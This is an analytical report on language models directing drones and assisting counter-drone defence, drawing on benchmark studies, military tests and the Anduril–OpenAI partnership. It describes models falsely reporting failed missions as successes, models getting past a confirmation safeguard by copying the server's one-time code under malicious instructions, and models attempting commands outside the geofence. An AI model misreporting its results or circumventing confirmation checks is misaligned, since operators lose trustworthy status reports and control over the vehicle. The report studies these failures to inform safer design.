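The pilot could make this correction because Yuan and colleagues' system first produces a written plan for the pilot to approve. After accepting it, the pilot clicks one button to compute a route, another to turn the route into a detailed path, and a third to upload the path. The pilot can still move individual waypoints, and a safety pilot watches the flight. Presenting the plan for approval lets a person take responsibility for choices the software made.

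This works only if the plan shows the operator the choices. "Four drones will protect the convoy," for example, leaves out how close a stranger may come before a drone blocks the way. The summary should also come from the commands the system is about to send. If a language model writes the commands and then describes them separately, the description may not match. Ordinary software can produce a dull but accurate description directly from the commands.

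A military operator may also have too little time. Yuan and colleagues' pilot can study a map before take-off, whereas the convoy's escort commander has three minutes. According to Breaking Defense, a major technical challenge is building an orchestrator that can revise its plan without stopping to ask the operator, who may be out of reach because of jamming. In that case the operator has approved the original plan but not the revision. In the same official announcement, Donovan demands that humans always understand what the system is doing and says he wants to act "at increased speed and tempo". These two goals will be difficult to meet together because every revision takes time to read.

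Operators can partly deal with this by approving limits in advance. NextGen Defense reports that swarms in the contest must stay within clearly defined limits set by the human operator. An operator could, for example, forbid drones to leave a certain area or come within 500 metres of any boat, but the software would still choose what the drones do within those limits.

### What a conventional planner decides

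Another way to limit the model is to have conventional planning software make the remaining choices. The two anonymous sources' account of OpenAI's role, together with the bid document's description of Noda AI's software, suggests this arrangement. Yuan and colleagues give a more detailed example. Their language model identifies the kind of places a pilot wants to visit, a map service finds candidates, and a conventional program selects the route. The program gives each leg a score and chooses the route with the lowest total:

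score of a leg = α × cost − (1 − α) × benefit

The cost might be distance or fuel, and the benefit might be a shop's customer rating. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of cost against benefit. In one demonstration, a drone visits a pharmacy on its way from Indianapolis to Purdue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nearby pharmacy has a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, while a better one farther away has a cost of 14 and a benefit of 9. With α at 0.5, the nearby pharmacy scores 3.5 and the farther one 2.5, so the planner chooses the farther one because its score is lower. With α at 0.8, the scores are 7.4 and 9.4, so the planner chooses the nearby one. The choice changes when α passes 0.6.

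The choice of pharmacy depends on α, a number somebody set beforehand. The language model did not make the choice, and the pilot's words did not settle it. This has clear advantages over leaving the choice to a language model, because an engineer can inspect the number, test different values and explain the result afterwards. However, the values people set may not be sensible. For the pharmacy flight, Yuan and colleagues set their path planner to prioritise a short distance over avoiding bad weather and restricted airspace.

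A planner for convoy escorts might need weights for how bad it is to delay a ship, lose a drone or injure a bystander. The people who chose those weights would be making decisions about force long before anyone gave an order. Armed forces would probably prefer that a commander and a lawyer make those decisions rather than a language model, but they could only arrange this if they knew the weights existed.

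The planner also depends on the language model's description of the problem. If a pilot asks to arrive before an airport closes and the model leaves out the closing time, the planner may choose a route that arrives too late. With the convoy, the description might include a list of which tracks count as threats. If the model supplied that list, the planner would work out how best to deal with targets the model had chosen. The planner would be a meaningful safeguard only if the list came from an operator or from separate software under approved rules.

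### The scale from parser to autopilot

Yuan and colleagues place these arrangements on a five-level scale. At each higher level, the language model takes over work from a separate program or a person.

| Level | The model's output | What remains outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | The start, the destination and places of interest | Route planner, path planner, control platform and safety pilot |
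| 2. Route planner | An ordered list of places | Path planner, control platform and safety pilot |
| 3. Path planner | Detailed waypoints with latitude, longitude and altitude | Control platform and safety pilot |
| 4. Executor | A complete trajectory, including take-off, landing and mission patterns | Safety pilot |
| 5. Autopilot | Actions and explanations of them | A human whom the system can ask for help |

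A parser has to recognise the items its developers specified. A model that plans routes must also infer what the pilot wants. If someone asks for an aircraft "as quickly as possible", it should choose the fastest route over the cheapest. To plan a detailed path, the model needs the rules for different kinds of airspace. An executor must account for the type of aircraft, because a multirotor can hover over a herd of yaks but a fixed-wing drone has to circle.

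At Level 5 the model would handle the whole mission, including unexpected events. If the drone hit a bird, for example, the model would stabilise it, check for damage, ask a pilot for help if necessary and warn other drones. Yuan and colleagues call this an autopilot, though the model would use maps, air traffic information and flight controls through other software rather than move the control surfaces directly.

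Yuan and colleagues built only Level 1. They judged the general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o, insufficient for the higher levels, which they propose as future research. The evidence for Level 1 is also limited, because they present three demonstrations and report no success rate over repeated requests. One demonstration shows that the programs can pass a plan from one to the next, but the plan is for a trip from New York to Los Angeles at about 30,000 feet, and the aircraft they describe can reach only 4,000 metres (roughly 13,000 feet).

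In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, language models went beyond parsing and called the drone's flight functions themselves, without a separate route planner between the model and the server. Such a system is hard to place on the scale, because the model may choose the waypoints while fixed software still checks every command.

The role the anonymous sources described for OpenAI corresponds to Level 1. The level of the SpaceX and xAI entry is unknown. A company can build the entire system and still use a conventional planner for most of it.

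The scale measures how much of the flight the model plans, not how close the model comes to using force. A Level 1 parser could pass on an order to attack, while a Level 5 system could be used only to deliver medicine. Judging a weapon system also requires knowing which component identifies targets, which one selects among them, and who approves the attack.

The same model can also decide more when the order is vaguer. It may act as a parser for "move 5 kilometers east" and as a path planner for "search the bay", if its permitted output includes waypoints. It is therefore difficult to confirm that a model only translates by testing a few exact commands. A customer would need to see the list of permitted outputs and the logs from deliberately vague orders.

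### Military tests outside the contest

Primordial Labs, a Connecticut company, makes a voice interface called Anura for directing uncrewed systems. Breaking Defense reports that the company says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for U.S. Army special operators and demonstrated them to reporters. Strachan lists uses ranging from directing one vehicle to coordinating mixed teams. Neither source gives figures for how well Anura handles vague orders, so the tests are better evidence of interest in voice control than of its reliability.

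Strachan mentions two similar university-built interfaces for underwater vehicles, Word2Wave, from the University of Florida, and OceanChat, from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame. Both use language models to turn instructions into mission plans. The US Naval Research Laboratory has studied speech alongside gestures, touch and visual displays, including how to accommodate different accents. These are research projects rather than field trials of armed swarms.

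The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project comes closer to the use of force, although its published tests cover the swarm's autonomy, not plain-language orders. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that, according to officials, an exercise early that year was the first in which a drone swarm used live force on American soil.

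Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be right if the operator picked the tanks and the lead drone then located them. A language model placed between the operator and this swarm might only pass on the operator's choice, and the swarm's own software would still arrange the attack.

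Officials planned a larger Swarm Forge event for 22 to 26 June 2026. According to DefenseScoop, each swarm had to fly at least four drones at once, and the project aimed to combine drones and control software from different suppliers. Officials wanted swarms to complete whole missions autonomously, including finding and attacking a target. They asked for "minimal operator intervention" while requiring the systems to stay under "meaningful human command".

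They also wanted target-recognition software whose confidence thresholds could change during a mission. If the threshold for calling an object a tank fell from 90 to 70 per cent, the swarm could treat more objects as tanks, including more that were not tanks. This could happen even with the same order from the operator and a perfect translation of it.

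## How reliably language models fly drones in tests

Even a language model that only translates orders can get them wrong, and one that also plans the flight has more chances to make mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' survey, drone developers rated the technical maturity of language models below 3 out of 5 for every drone task.

A single rating does not distinguish between three kinds of reliability. The first is issuing valid commands, which means calling functions that exist with values the software accepts. The second is producing the result the operator wanted. The third is continuing to do so on a long mission, after dozens of commands, some of which have failed.

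Large models now rarely issue invalid commands. In Ramos Silva and Burke's main tests on one simulated autopilot, eleven models made 14,769 calls, and only four named a function that did not exist. But a valid command can still be wrong for the mission, such as an order to fly home when the drone is only halfway to the place it was supposed to visit.

### Ten missions in a simulator

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote ten missions as plain requests of a paragraph or less. In one, the model must take the drone up to 20 metres, hold it there for about ten seconds and land. Others are a flight to a point 60 metres north, a square path, an L-shaped route that the autopilot flies from an uploaded plan, and a return to launch. In another, the model must change an autopilot setting, prove that the change took effect and change it back. The rest are a trip to the nearest hospital, a long survey and two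 orders the drone must not carry out.

The harness sent each request once and gave no further help. A separate program recorded the drone's position, and the researchers scored each trial from records like these, not from the model's own account. Each of the eleven main models attempted eight of the missions five times on each of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Including the hospital trips, long surveys and smaller tests of other models, the study has 1,037 scored trials, 1,010 of them simulated and 27 on real drones. Overall, 914 trials passed and 123 failed.

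Eight of the eleven models completed 90 to 100 per cent of their trials on the six ordinary missions with ArduPilot, and seven did so with PX4. The lowest scores were about 76 per cent on ArduPilot and 60 per cent on PX4. The study calls all six "flying missions", although one is the change of settings.

The autopilots differed most clearly on the uploaded route. Five models flew it successfully every time on ArduPilot, while three did on PX4 and another three failed all five attempts there. Part of the gap came from a fault in the researchers' server. In the failures that remained after they fixed it, the drone climbed but stayed above its launch point.

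Five trials per mission leave a lot of room for luck. Ramos Silva and Burke use Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate which success rates are compatible with a small sample. When all *n* trials succeed, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is:

n ÷ (n + 3.84)

A model that passes five out of five trials could have a true success rate as low as 57 per cent, and one that passes 30 out of 30 could have a rate as low as 89 per cent. The results are good evidence that most of these models can fly short missions, but there are too few trials to rank the best models.

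The researchers also changed four rules after some of the flights, and all four changes could only help the models. For example, they increased the distance that counted as arrival from 15 to 20 metres, to match the distance the server gave the models. That change turned only three scored failures into passes.

For comparison, a fixed program with no language model passed all eight missions it could run. Language models are useful for requests that nobody programmed, such as finding a hospital. In the hospital mission, the models combined a map service with the drone's functions and passed 37 of 51 scored trials.

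### Failures reported as successes

The largest group of failures came from commands sent too early. When a model orders a drone to fly 60 metres north, the server's first reply means only that it has accepted the command. The function's description includes an instruction to check that the drone has arrived. In 20 trials the model sent the next command without checking, and in all 20 it reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded.

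Models reported success in 62 of the study's 123 failed trials. In 30 of those, the model was repeating a false message from the server. The other 32 reports were the models' own errors. One model reported the mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

Models did much better when an error was plain to see. In 18 failed trials of this kind, no model claimed success. Models also often recovered from errors. On ArduPilot, 46 of 67 ordinary trials with at least one rejected or failed call still ended in success, as did 39 of 74 on PX4. Four models recovered every time on ArduPilot, while two versions of Grok 4.20 never did.

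An operator who reads only the model's final message would therefore miss about half of the failures. The operator also needs the position data, preferably from software that bypasses the model.

### Real drones in a cage

The real flights took place mostly in a netted outdoor cage, with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. On the main flight day, the server limited the drones to a height of 3 metres and a speed of 2 metres a second. Of the 27 scored trials, 25 passed, and the models aborted the other two.

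One mission, which was new to the models, required them to roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move exactly one metre that way and land. Models from five providers each completed it on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 drone, but these ten successes took twenty attempts. A sixth model, which took longer to produce each command, succeeded on its fifth attempt.

One of the real drones also had a problem that the simulator had not shown. Nearby electronics warmed the pressure sensor that measures height. When the propellers started, their airflow cooled the sensor, and the height reading rose as if the drone had climbed. The autopilot descended to compensate, while every display showed a steady height.

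### What delay does

A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call, so the length of a pause depends on how many calls it makes and how long each one takes. In 110 simulated trials of the mission with a ten-second hover, the median hover was 8.3 seconds, but individual hovers ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Only 26 of the hovers were within two seconds of the requested time. All 110 trials still passed because the scoring did not cover duration.

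Rewording the request did not fix the hover times on the real drones. In four flights with a plain request to hover for ten seconds, the drone hovered for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. In five others, the prompt told the model to keep checking until the time had passed, and the drone hovered too long every time, once for 41.3 seconds instead of five.

The main models typically took roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds to make a decision. Sending a command to the server and getting the result back added 0.17 to 0.50 seconds. Models that the researchers reached through a broker, a company that passes requests on to other providers, had median times of up to 22.2 seconds.

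On the real drones, making a decision and carrying out the command took at least about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and 4.6 seconds with PX4. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers about 19 or 46 metres in that time. The autopilot keeps the drone stable throughout, so the delay hardly matters on a survey, but it matters a great deal if the drone has to react to something that is also moving.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that steer a drone from camera images in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. At each step the model receives a picture and returns one of four actions: fly towards a point in the picture, turn, hold still to think, or declare arrival. A run succeeds if the model declares arrival while the drone is close to the target and has it in view. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4 per cent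 of its 160 simulated runs. Its success rate was 87.5 per cent when the target stood still in plain view and 47.5 per cent when the target was moving and started out of sight.

Response time may partly explain how well models follow moving targets. A target moving at 2 metres a second, a brisk walk, would travel 7 metres in the median 3.5 seconds that Gemini 3.7 Flash took per step, and 2.8 metres in the 1.4 seconds that GPT-5 took. In the flights that Park and colleagues illustrate, the drone had to get within 5 metres of the target. GPT-5 was the best model at finding and following hidden moving targets, scoring 65 per cent. Other factors matter too, because Claude Opus 5 was faster than Gemini 3.7 Flash but scored lower on moving targets.

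Small models had a different weakness. Qwen3.5-9B flew close enough to the target in 63.1 per cent of its runs but succeeded in only 21.2 per cent, because it often failed to declare that it had arrived. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by training a model with only 2 billion weights on artificial flight examples, which raised its success rate from 0 to 31.2 per cent. They report that the trained model beat the largest models on a real drone, where delay mattered more than in simulation.

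### The long survey

Ramos Silva and Burke's longest mission is a survey of sixteen waypoints that takes more than ten minutes. Nine different models each supervised one scored trial of this mission, and six of those trials failed.

They trace the failures to where the system kept its record of the mission. The starting point, the list of legs and the condition for finishing existed only in the model's context, the text that the harness sends to the model each round. The server tracked only the current leg, yet it could send messages saying that the whole mission was complete.

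Suppose the drone reaches the fourth waypoint and the server reports "mission complete". The model should check this message against the original request, which comes before dozens of status reports in the prompt. If it accepts the message without checking, it brings the drone home with twelve waypoints unvisited.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the record of the mission should also report the mission's progress. In another test, the autopilot held the whole route and the server tracked progress. The program that started the mission lost its connection for four minutes, but the drone flew on and completed all 19 items of a 37.8-minute plan. This shows that a long flight can continue without a model watching it. The program was a fixed script, however, so the test does not show that a language model would have done as well.

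The diagnosis is plausible, but nine single trials are weak evidence for it. Three models finished the survey under the same conditions, so better models may solve part of the problem. Some models also kept failing on the shorter uploaded route after the researchers had corrected the server, so the false messages were not the only problem.

### Groups of drones

Coordinating several drones is harder than flying one. Iannoli and colleagues tested six models on controlling a swarm of ten simulated drones, running each of four missions ten times per model. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for four of the models.

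| Mission | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 4.7 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 20 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 100 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Form a star | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 40 | 30 | 90 | 50 |

The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, never completed the irrigation mission. Qwen formed the star in two runs and Claude Haiku in none.

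The planning tool takes over some geometry. It divides the area into cells, one for each drone, and finds a height from which the camera can see the whole cell:

height = half the cell's diagonal ÷ tan(half the camera's viewing angle)

A cell of 80 by 150 metres has a diagonal of 170 metres. If the camera has a viewing angle of 90 degrees, the drone must fly at 85 metres for the camera to cover the whole cell. Without the tool, the model has to calculate this height itself, and Grok never managed it.

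The versions with and without the tool had different rules, which may explain why GPT-5.2 appears to do far better without it. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and stop its motors, whereas a run without it could pass if a single drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided. GPT-5.2 often got the swarm to the right places but then failed to finish the landing.

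The irrigation mission tested whether a model could apply a simple rule. The drones had to collect readings from three humidity sensors and a thermometer, and the model had to turn on the water if average humidity was 57 per cent or lower or the temperature was at least 30 degrees. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 tended to water too often and DeepSeek too rarely.

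*MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a much larger set of 1,500 simulated tasks in which models assign targets, search areas and organise patrols. The model receives only what its drones can observe nearby, and 9,396 hidden checks test whether it has done what each task required. The system passed 30.6 per cent of the tasks with a common method that alternates between reasoning and action, and 57.9 per cent with a more structured program that also kept a memory, made a plan and verified the result. The comparison does not isolate the effect of verification.

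Dividing the work among several models can also help. Park and colleagues had a single model fly four drones, then had the same model command four other models that each flew one drone. The table shows the percentage of 30 missions that succeeded.

| Model | Flying all four drones | Commanding four pilot models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
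| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

A large model that flew all four drones took about 7 seconds to produce each set of actions, so the fleet moved about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 times when each drone had its own pilot. Part of the improvement may come from better pilots, because all four pilots were copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, whichever model was in command. The fairest comparison is therefore the row with Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in command, which shows a gain of 23 percentage points.

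In the hardest missions, the drones had to find three numbers, add them and enter the corridor marked with the sum. As commanders, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80 per cent of these missions, and no other model exceeded 40 per cent. Some of the weaker models' successes were luck, since a drone often reached the right corridor when the commander's orders did not contain the correct sum.

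### How small errors add up

A small error rate becomes a large one over a long mission. If every command has the same chance of success, errors are independent, and one error ruins the mission, then:

chance of mission success = (chance of success per command)^(number of commands)

A model that carries out each command correctly 95 per cent of the time will complete twenty in a row without an error about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per command, that rises to about 82 per cent.

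These figures change if the system can detect an error and try again. Let *p* be the chance that a command succeeds and *d* the share of errors that the system detects. With one retry, the chance of success for each command becomes:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

If the chance *p* that a command succeeds is 0.95, and the system detects 80 per cent of errors and retries once after each detected error, the chance of success rises to 0.988. The chance that twenty commands all succeed rises from 36 to 79 per cent. The table gives this twenty-command figure with the same retry rule.

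| Share of errors detected | 95% success per command | 99% success per command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| 80 per cent | 79% | 96% |
| All | 95% | 99.8% |

A model that succeeds on 95 per cent of commands does better than one that succeeds on 99 per cent if all of the first model's errors are detected and only half of the second's. Improving the checks can therefore help as much as buying a better model. The false reports of success are so damaging because nobody retries a command that appears to have worked.

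Real missions do not follow the formula exactly. In Ramos Silva and Burke's main ArduPilot tests, models made about 34 calls per trial, many of them only to read the drone's position. If any single error had ruined a mission, a 90 per cent success rate would have required about 99.7 per cent success per call. The models may have been that accurate, but they also corrected some of their errors, according to the recovery figures.

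Errors also tend to occur together. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, each task had about six hidden checks, and the better program passed 72 per cent of all checks. If it had passed or failed each check independently, it would have passed all six only about 14 per cent of the time. It passed 57.9 per cent of tasks, so the failed checks must have been concentrated in certain tasks. A model that misunderstands an order will probably fail several checks at once, and a retry may repeat the same misunderstanding.

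Some errors also rule out a retry. A drone can repeat a missed turn, but not a flight into a building.

### Checks between the model and the vehicle

Designers place checks outside the model because the model can produce different commands from the same request, and a mistake in its context can affect everything it does next. A fixed rule in ordinary software has neither weakness. Every command must pass through the checks, or the model could bypass them by calling another function.

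Ramos Silva and Burke's server checks commands against the drone's state as well as fixed limits on height, speed and area. When it has no recent position data, it blocks takeoff and flights to new locations but still allows landing. On the simulated flights, the checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command, far less than the model's own delay.

A geofence is a boundary that the drone may not cross. An autopilot can have its own geofence, but someone may have switched it off, so the server keeps a separate one. Ramos Silva and Burke tested the server's geofence with an order to fly 50 kilometres north. The model declined the order in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it tried to comply, and the server blocked the command. No drone left the permitted zone. During a flight with a real drone, the server also rejected a target 30 metres outside the boundary.

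In 62 of the 110 trials, the model's command would have sent the drone out of the area if the geofence had not stopped it. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that the geofence is reliable than that the models are.

Confirmation is meant to stop dangerous commands that a model issues by accident. The server replies to such a command with a description of the consequences and a one-time code, and it carries out the command only if the model resends it with the code. In the tests with malicious instructions, the models that got past this step had copied the code from the server's reply. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore propose sending the confirmation through a channel that the model cannot write to, but they have not built this.

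The server logged every request and refusal, including 80,551 calls in the main tests. Logs let people find out what happened, though they cannot stop a bad command. The researchers needed them to distinguish the models' false reports from those that originated in the server.

Iannoli and colleagues rely partly on a weaker check. When a model tries to end a mission with drones still in the air, their software adds a reminder to the model's prompt. The model can still fail to act on the reminder, and the unfinished landings with GPT-5.2 suggest it did. A program that landed the drones itself would not depend on the model's next reply.

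Safety checks can also be faulty. Ramos Silva and Burke's server was supposed to send a drone home when its battery fell to 25 per cent, written in the code as 0.25. But one autopilot reported a 77 per cent charge as 77 instead of 0.77, so the check would not have worked with that autopilot if the researchers hadn't corrected it. In another trial, a model flew a drone to a hospital and set a new boundary around it. The server enforced that boundary by refusing every command that would have brought the drone home.

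Even a check that works perfectly enforces only the rules its designers wrote down. If a model chooses the wrong hospital inside the permitted area, the flight still passes the checks on height, speed and boundary. Catching that mistake requires a separate record of what the operator meant.

### Jamming, deception and combat

These tests are closer to civilian work than to combat. Iannoli and colleagues simulated clear, stable weather, and Ramos Silva and Burke used a private network that no enemy was trying to block. The four-minute loss of connection in the long flight resembles one effect of jamming, but jamming can also break the link between server and drone or disrupt satellite navigation. *α³-Bench* (2026) considers network problems, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as evaluating drone agents through conversation, and it does not put a drone under electronic attack.

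The studies also did not test deliberate deception. The targets in Park and colleagues' tests included chairs, cars and signs, with no disguises or nearby decoys, both of which an enemy would use. A model that recognises a parked car in 87.5 per cent of simple runs might do much worse against a dummy vehicle, and these scores can't be used to estimate how much worse.

The tests also do not measure how people and models work together under stress. Ramos Silva and Burke sent one carefully written request before each scored flight, but a soldier in combat may change the order halfway through.

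None of the drones carried a weapon, and the scoring reflects this. Ramos Silva and Burke's test counted a landing within 20 metres of the launch point as a return. Under Park and colleagues' rule, a run could succeed if any declaration of arrival was correct, even after a false one somewhere else. This rule is reasonable for a camera drone, which can move on and look again, but if a declaration led to an attack, a false one could kill someone before the correct one was made.

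## Language models in counter-drone defence and the Anduril–OpenAI partnership

Counter-drone defence means finding and stopping hostile drones. A crew defending a base may have only seconds to act, and people can die if it fires at the wrong aircraft or lets a hostile drone through. On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to work on counter-drone defence. How much a language model could help depends on which part of the job it does and how quickly the drone arrives.

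### From detection to assessment

The table divides counter-drone work into six stages. In practice the stages overlap, and a crew repeats some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Possible job for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar, camera or radio receiver picks up an object | Hardly any |
| Track | Sensor fusion adds further reports and estimates the object's course | Answering questions about the fused picture |
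| Identify | Operators and software work out what the object is and whose it is | Pointing a camera and describing the image |
| Decide | Someone with engagement authority chooses whether and how to stop it | Ranking threats and recommending a response |
| Defeat | A jammer, gun or interceptor acts on the drone | Passing the order to the effector |
| Assess | Sensors check whether the drone is still coming | Wording the report |

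Detection, a job for signal processing, limits every later step of counter-drone defence. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US Northern Command spokesperson as saying that by the time someone sees a small drone, "it might be too late to do anything about it".

Once the system has tracks, an operator could ask, "Which of these were not here ten minutes ago?" The model would turn the question into a database query, and ordinary software would run it. This is safer than having the model answer by reading a long list of tracks, because it might overlook one. Pointing a camera at a track requires authority to task, but an operator can easily reverse a bad choice. The main risk is that the camera will be following one track when it is needed on another.

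Identification is harder, partly because harmless objects usually outnumber hostile ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 objects pass a base in a week, that 10 are hostile, and that a model correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile ones but wrongly labels 2 per cent of the rest as hostile. On average it will raise 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones. About two in three alarms will be false, although the model labels about 98 per cent of all objects correctly.

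*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested language models on a simulated version of this problem. Four defending drones protected a region against intruders for 40 seconds, and language models chose the tasks on both sides. Some runs also included birds and civilian drones, and the defenders' models received a reference picture of each object. Any defender that collided with an object was lost. Over five runs, teams with a highly capable model lost no defenders to birds or civilian drones, while each team with a cheaper model lost three to five.

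The researchers then disguised the intruders as birds, using pictures of real drones built from taxidermy birds, with some mechanical parts still visible. The better model dropped the disguised intruders from pursuit in about 60 per cent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 per cent before. A one-sentence warning in the prompt cut this to between 0 and 25 per cent, but defenders can only give such a warning if they already know about the trick.

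If several drones arrive together, someone also has to decide which interceptor goes after which drone, which engineers call weapon–target assignment. Pairing off the nearest first can make the total flight distance longer than necessary. Suppose interceptor A is 3 kilometres from drone 1 and 4 from drone 2, while interceptor B is 4 kilometres from drone 1 and 9 from drone 2. If A takes drone 1, B has to fly 9 kilometres to drone 2, and the total is 12. If A takes drone 2 and B takes drone 1, the total is 8. The Hungarian algorithm, developed in the 1950s, always finds the lowest total when there are as many interceptors as targets.

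Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used GPT-4o mini to assign interceptors to targets in a simulation at the German Aerospace Center. The model received distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the priorities of three defended sites, and returned a list that matched ten interceptors with ten targets. A conventional program took over if the lists were repeatedly unusable. The interceptors stopped every target, but conventional algorithms performed about as well. The study presents one scenario, with targets that did not manoeuvre, so it gives little reason to prefer the language model.

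Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to set weights for distance, speed and priority. But they still prompted the model to prefer short distances and protect important sites, and left it to balance the two. Engineers can read the weights in a planner, but they cannot tell from the prompt how the model will strike that balance. The prompt also required every interceptor to have exactly one target, so the model could not recommend holding fire.

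The results of Ullah and colleagues favour a narrower role for language models. Intruders got through in 32 per cent of runs when one model commanded all four defenders, but in 15 per cent when each defender's model only adjusted its bids for tasks and a fixed auction procedure settled conflicts. Giving a cheap model more control over the bids raised the share of runs with a breach by 38 percentage points.

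A language model is least useful when it only passes an order to the effector. Saying "engage track 214 with the jammer" and waiting for the model takes longer than pressing a button beside the track, and one wrong digit in the track number would direct the jammer at something else.

### The time budget

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe a real system. A drone flies straight at a base at 30 metres a second, and the defenders must stop it 500 metres out. Their interceptor starts at the base and flies at 60 metres a second. The time left for everything except the interceptor's flight is:

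spare time = (detection distance − 500) ÷ 30 − 500 ÷ 60

If the defenders detect the drone at 3 kilometres, it needs about 83 seconds to reach the 500-metre line. The interceptor needs about 8 of those seconds, which leaves 75 for confirming the track, identifying the drone, deciding and launching. If they detect it at 1 kilometre, they have about 8 seconds for those steps. A drone flying twice as fast would leave them 33 seconds if detected at 3 kilometres and none if detected at 1 kilometre.

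The table assumes that each model call takes 2 seconds, the median in Ullah and colleagues' study. The times for people and cameras are invented.

| Task | Assumed time | With 75 seconds | With 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the tracks | 4 s for two calls, 5 s to ask and read | Fits | Does not fit |
| Point a camera and judge the image | 2 s for the call, 3 s to turn, 5 s to look | Fits | Does not fit |
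| Rank several threats | 2 s for the call, 3 s to read | Fits | Leaves about 3 s to decide and launch |
| Recommend a response with reasons | 4 s for two calls, 10 s to read | Fits | Does not fit |
| Pass a spoken order to an effector | 2 s to speak, 2 s for the call | Fits | Leaves about 4 s for everything else |

The five tasks take 42 seconds in sequence, so a crew with 75 seconds could use all of them and have 33 seconds left. If the crew had only 8 seconds, ordinary software would have to turn the camera and rank the threats without waiting for a question. A language model could still help beforehand by turning a commander's spoken priorities into settings for that software.

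A slow model can use up nearly all of even the longer, 75-second budget. The slowest one on Ramos Silva and Burke's laptop typically took about 35 seconds per decision, so two decisions would take 70 seconds. Some units may have to rely on local hardware. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) says the risk of leaking sensitive data makes cloud models incompatible with air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. The paper also cites evidence that models interpreting aerial images can make overconfident errors, which are especially problematic when the operator has five seconds to look.

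Allowing time for a second shot reduces the spare time further. If the crew needs 3 seconds to see that the first interceptor has failed, that interceptor must reach the drone 840 metres out. If the crew detects the drone at 3 kilometres, this cuts the spare time from 75 to 58 seconds. If they detect it at 1 kilometre, a second shot is impossible, because they would have had to launch the first interceptor almost 9 seconds before detecting the drone.

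Large groups of drones make automation more attractive. If ten arrive together, one operator has an average of 7.5 seconds for each, even if they are detected 3 kilometres away. A model could rank all ten in a single call, but the operator would have very little time to check the ranking.

Neither simulation establishes that language models can keep up with a real attack. Ullah and colleagues paused the simulated clock during each call to a model and counted the call as 0.1 seconds, so that response times would not affect their comparison of the teams' decisions. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in that time, but 60 metres in the 2 seconds a typical call took. Ullah and colleagues do not claim that their set-up represents a deployed counter-drone system. Autenrieb and Ostermann's model took 1 to 2 seconds per query, but their simulated battle lasted 290 seconds.

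### The partnership announced in December 2024

ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reproduces Anduril's press release, which said the companies planned to combine OpenAI's advanced models with Anduril's defence systems and Lattice. The release mentions GPT-4o and o1 only as examples of what OpenAI makes, but Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI* reported that the companies would combine those two models with Anduril's systems.

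The companies said in broad terms that they would "explore" how models could rapidly combine urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their awareness of the situation. An Anduril spokesperson said in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* that OpenAI's tools would help assess drone threats more quickly and accurately. These descriptions fit a model that answers questions about tracks or ranks threats. The release also mentions improving the ability to "respond" to threats, which could mean anything from wording an alert to launching an interceptor.

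The companies planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations, not only to integrate existing products. Anduril did not specify in the release which model the companies would train, what the library contained or who would control the result. Training on operators' reports might improve a model's military vocabulary, while training on sensor data might teach it to recognise particular drones.

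The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to Defense One. The publication speculates that the deal may be connected to a $100 million Pentagon contract Anduril had won for organising battlefield data. It associates that contract with both deploying uncrewed weapons and defending against them. Anduril declined to specify the bases where the models would operate, according to TRT World's *OpenAI’s battlefield foray, led by self-described ‘radical zionist’*, an article hostile to the partnership.

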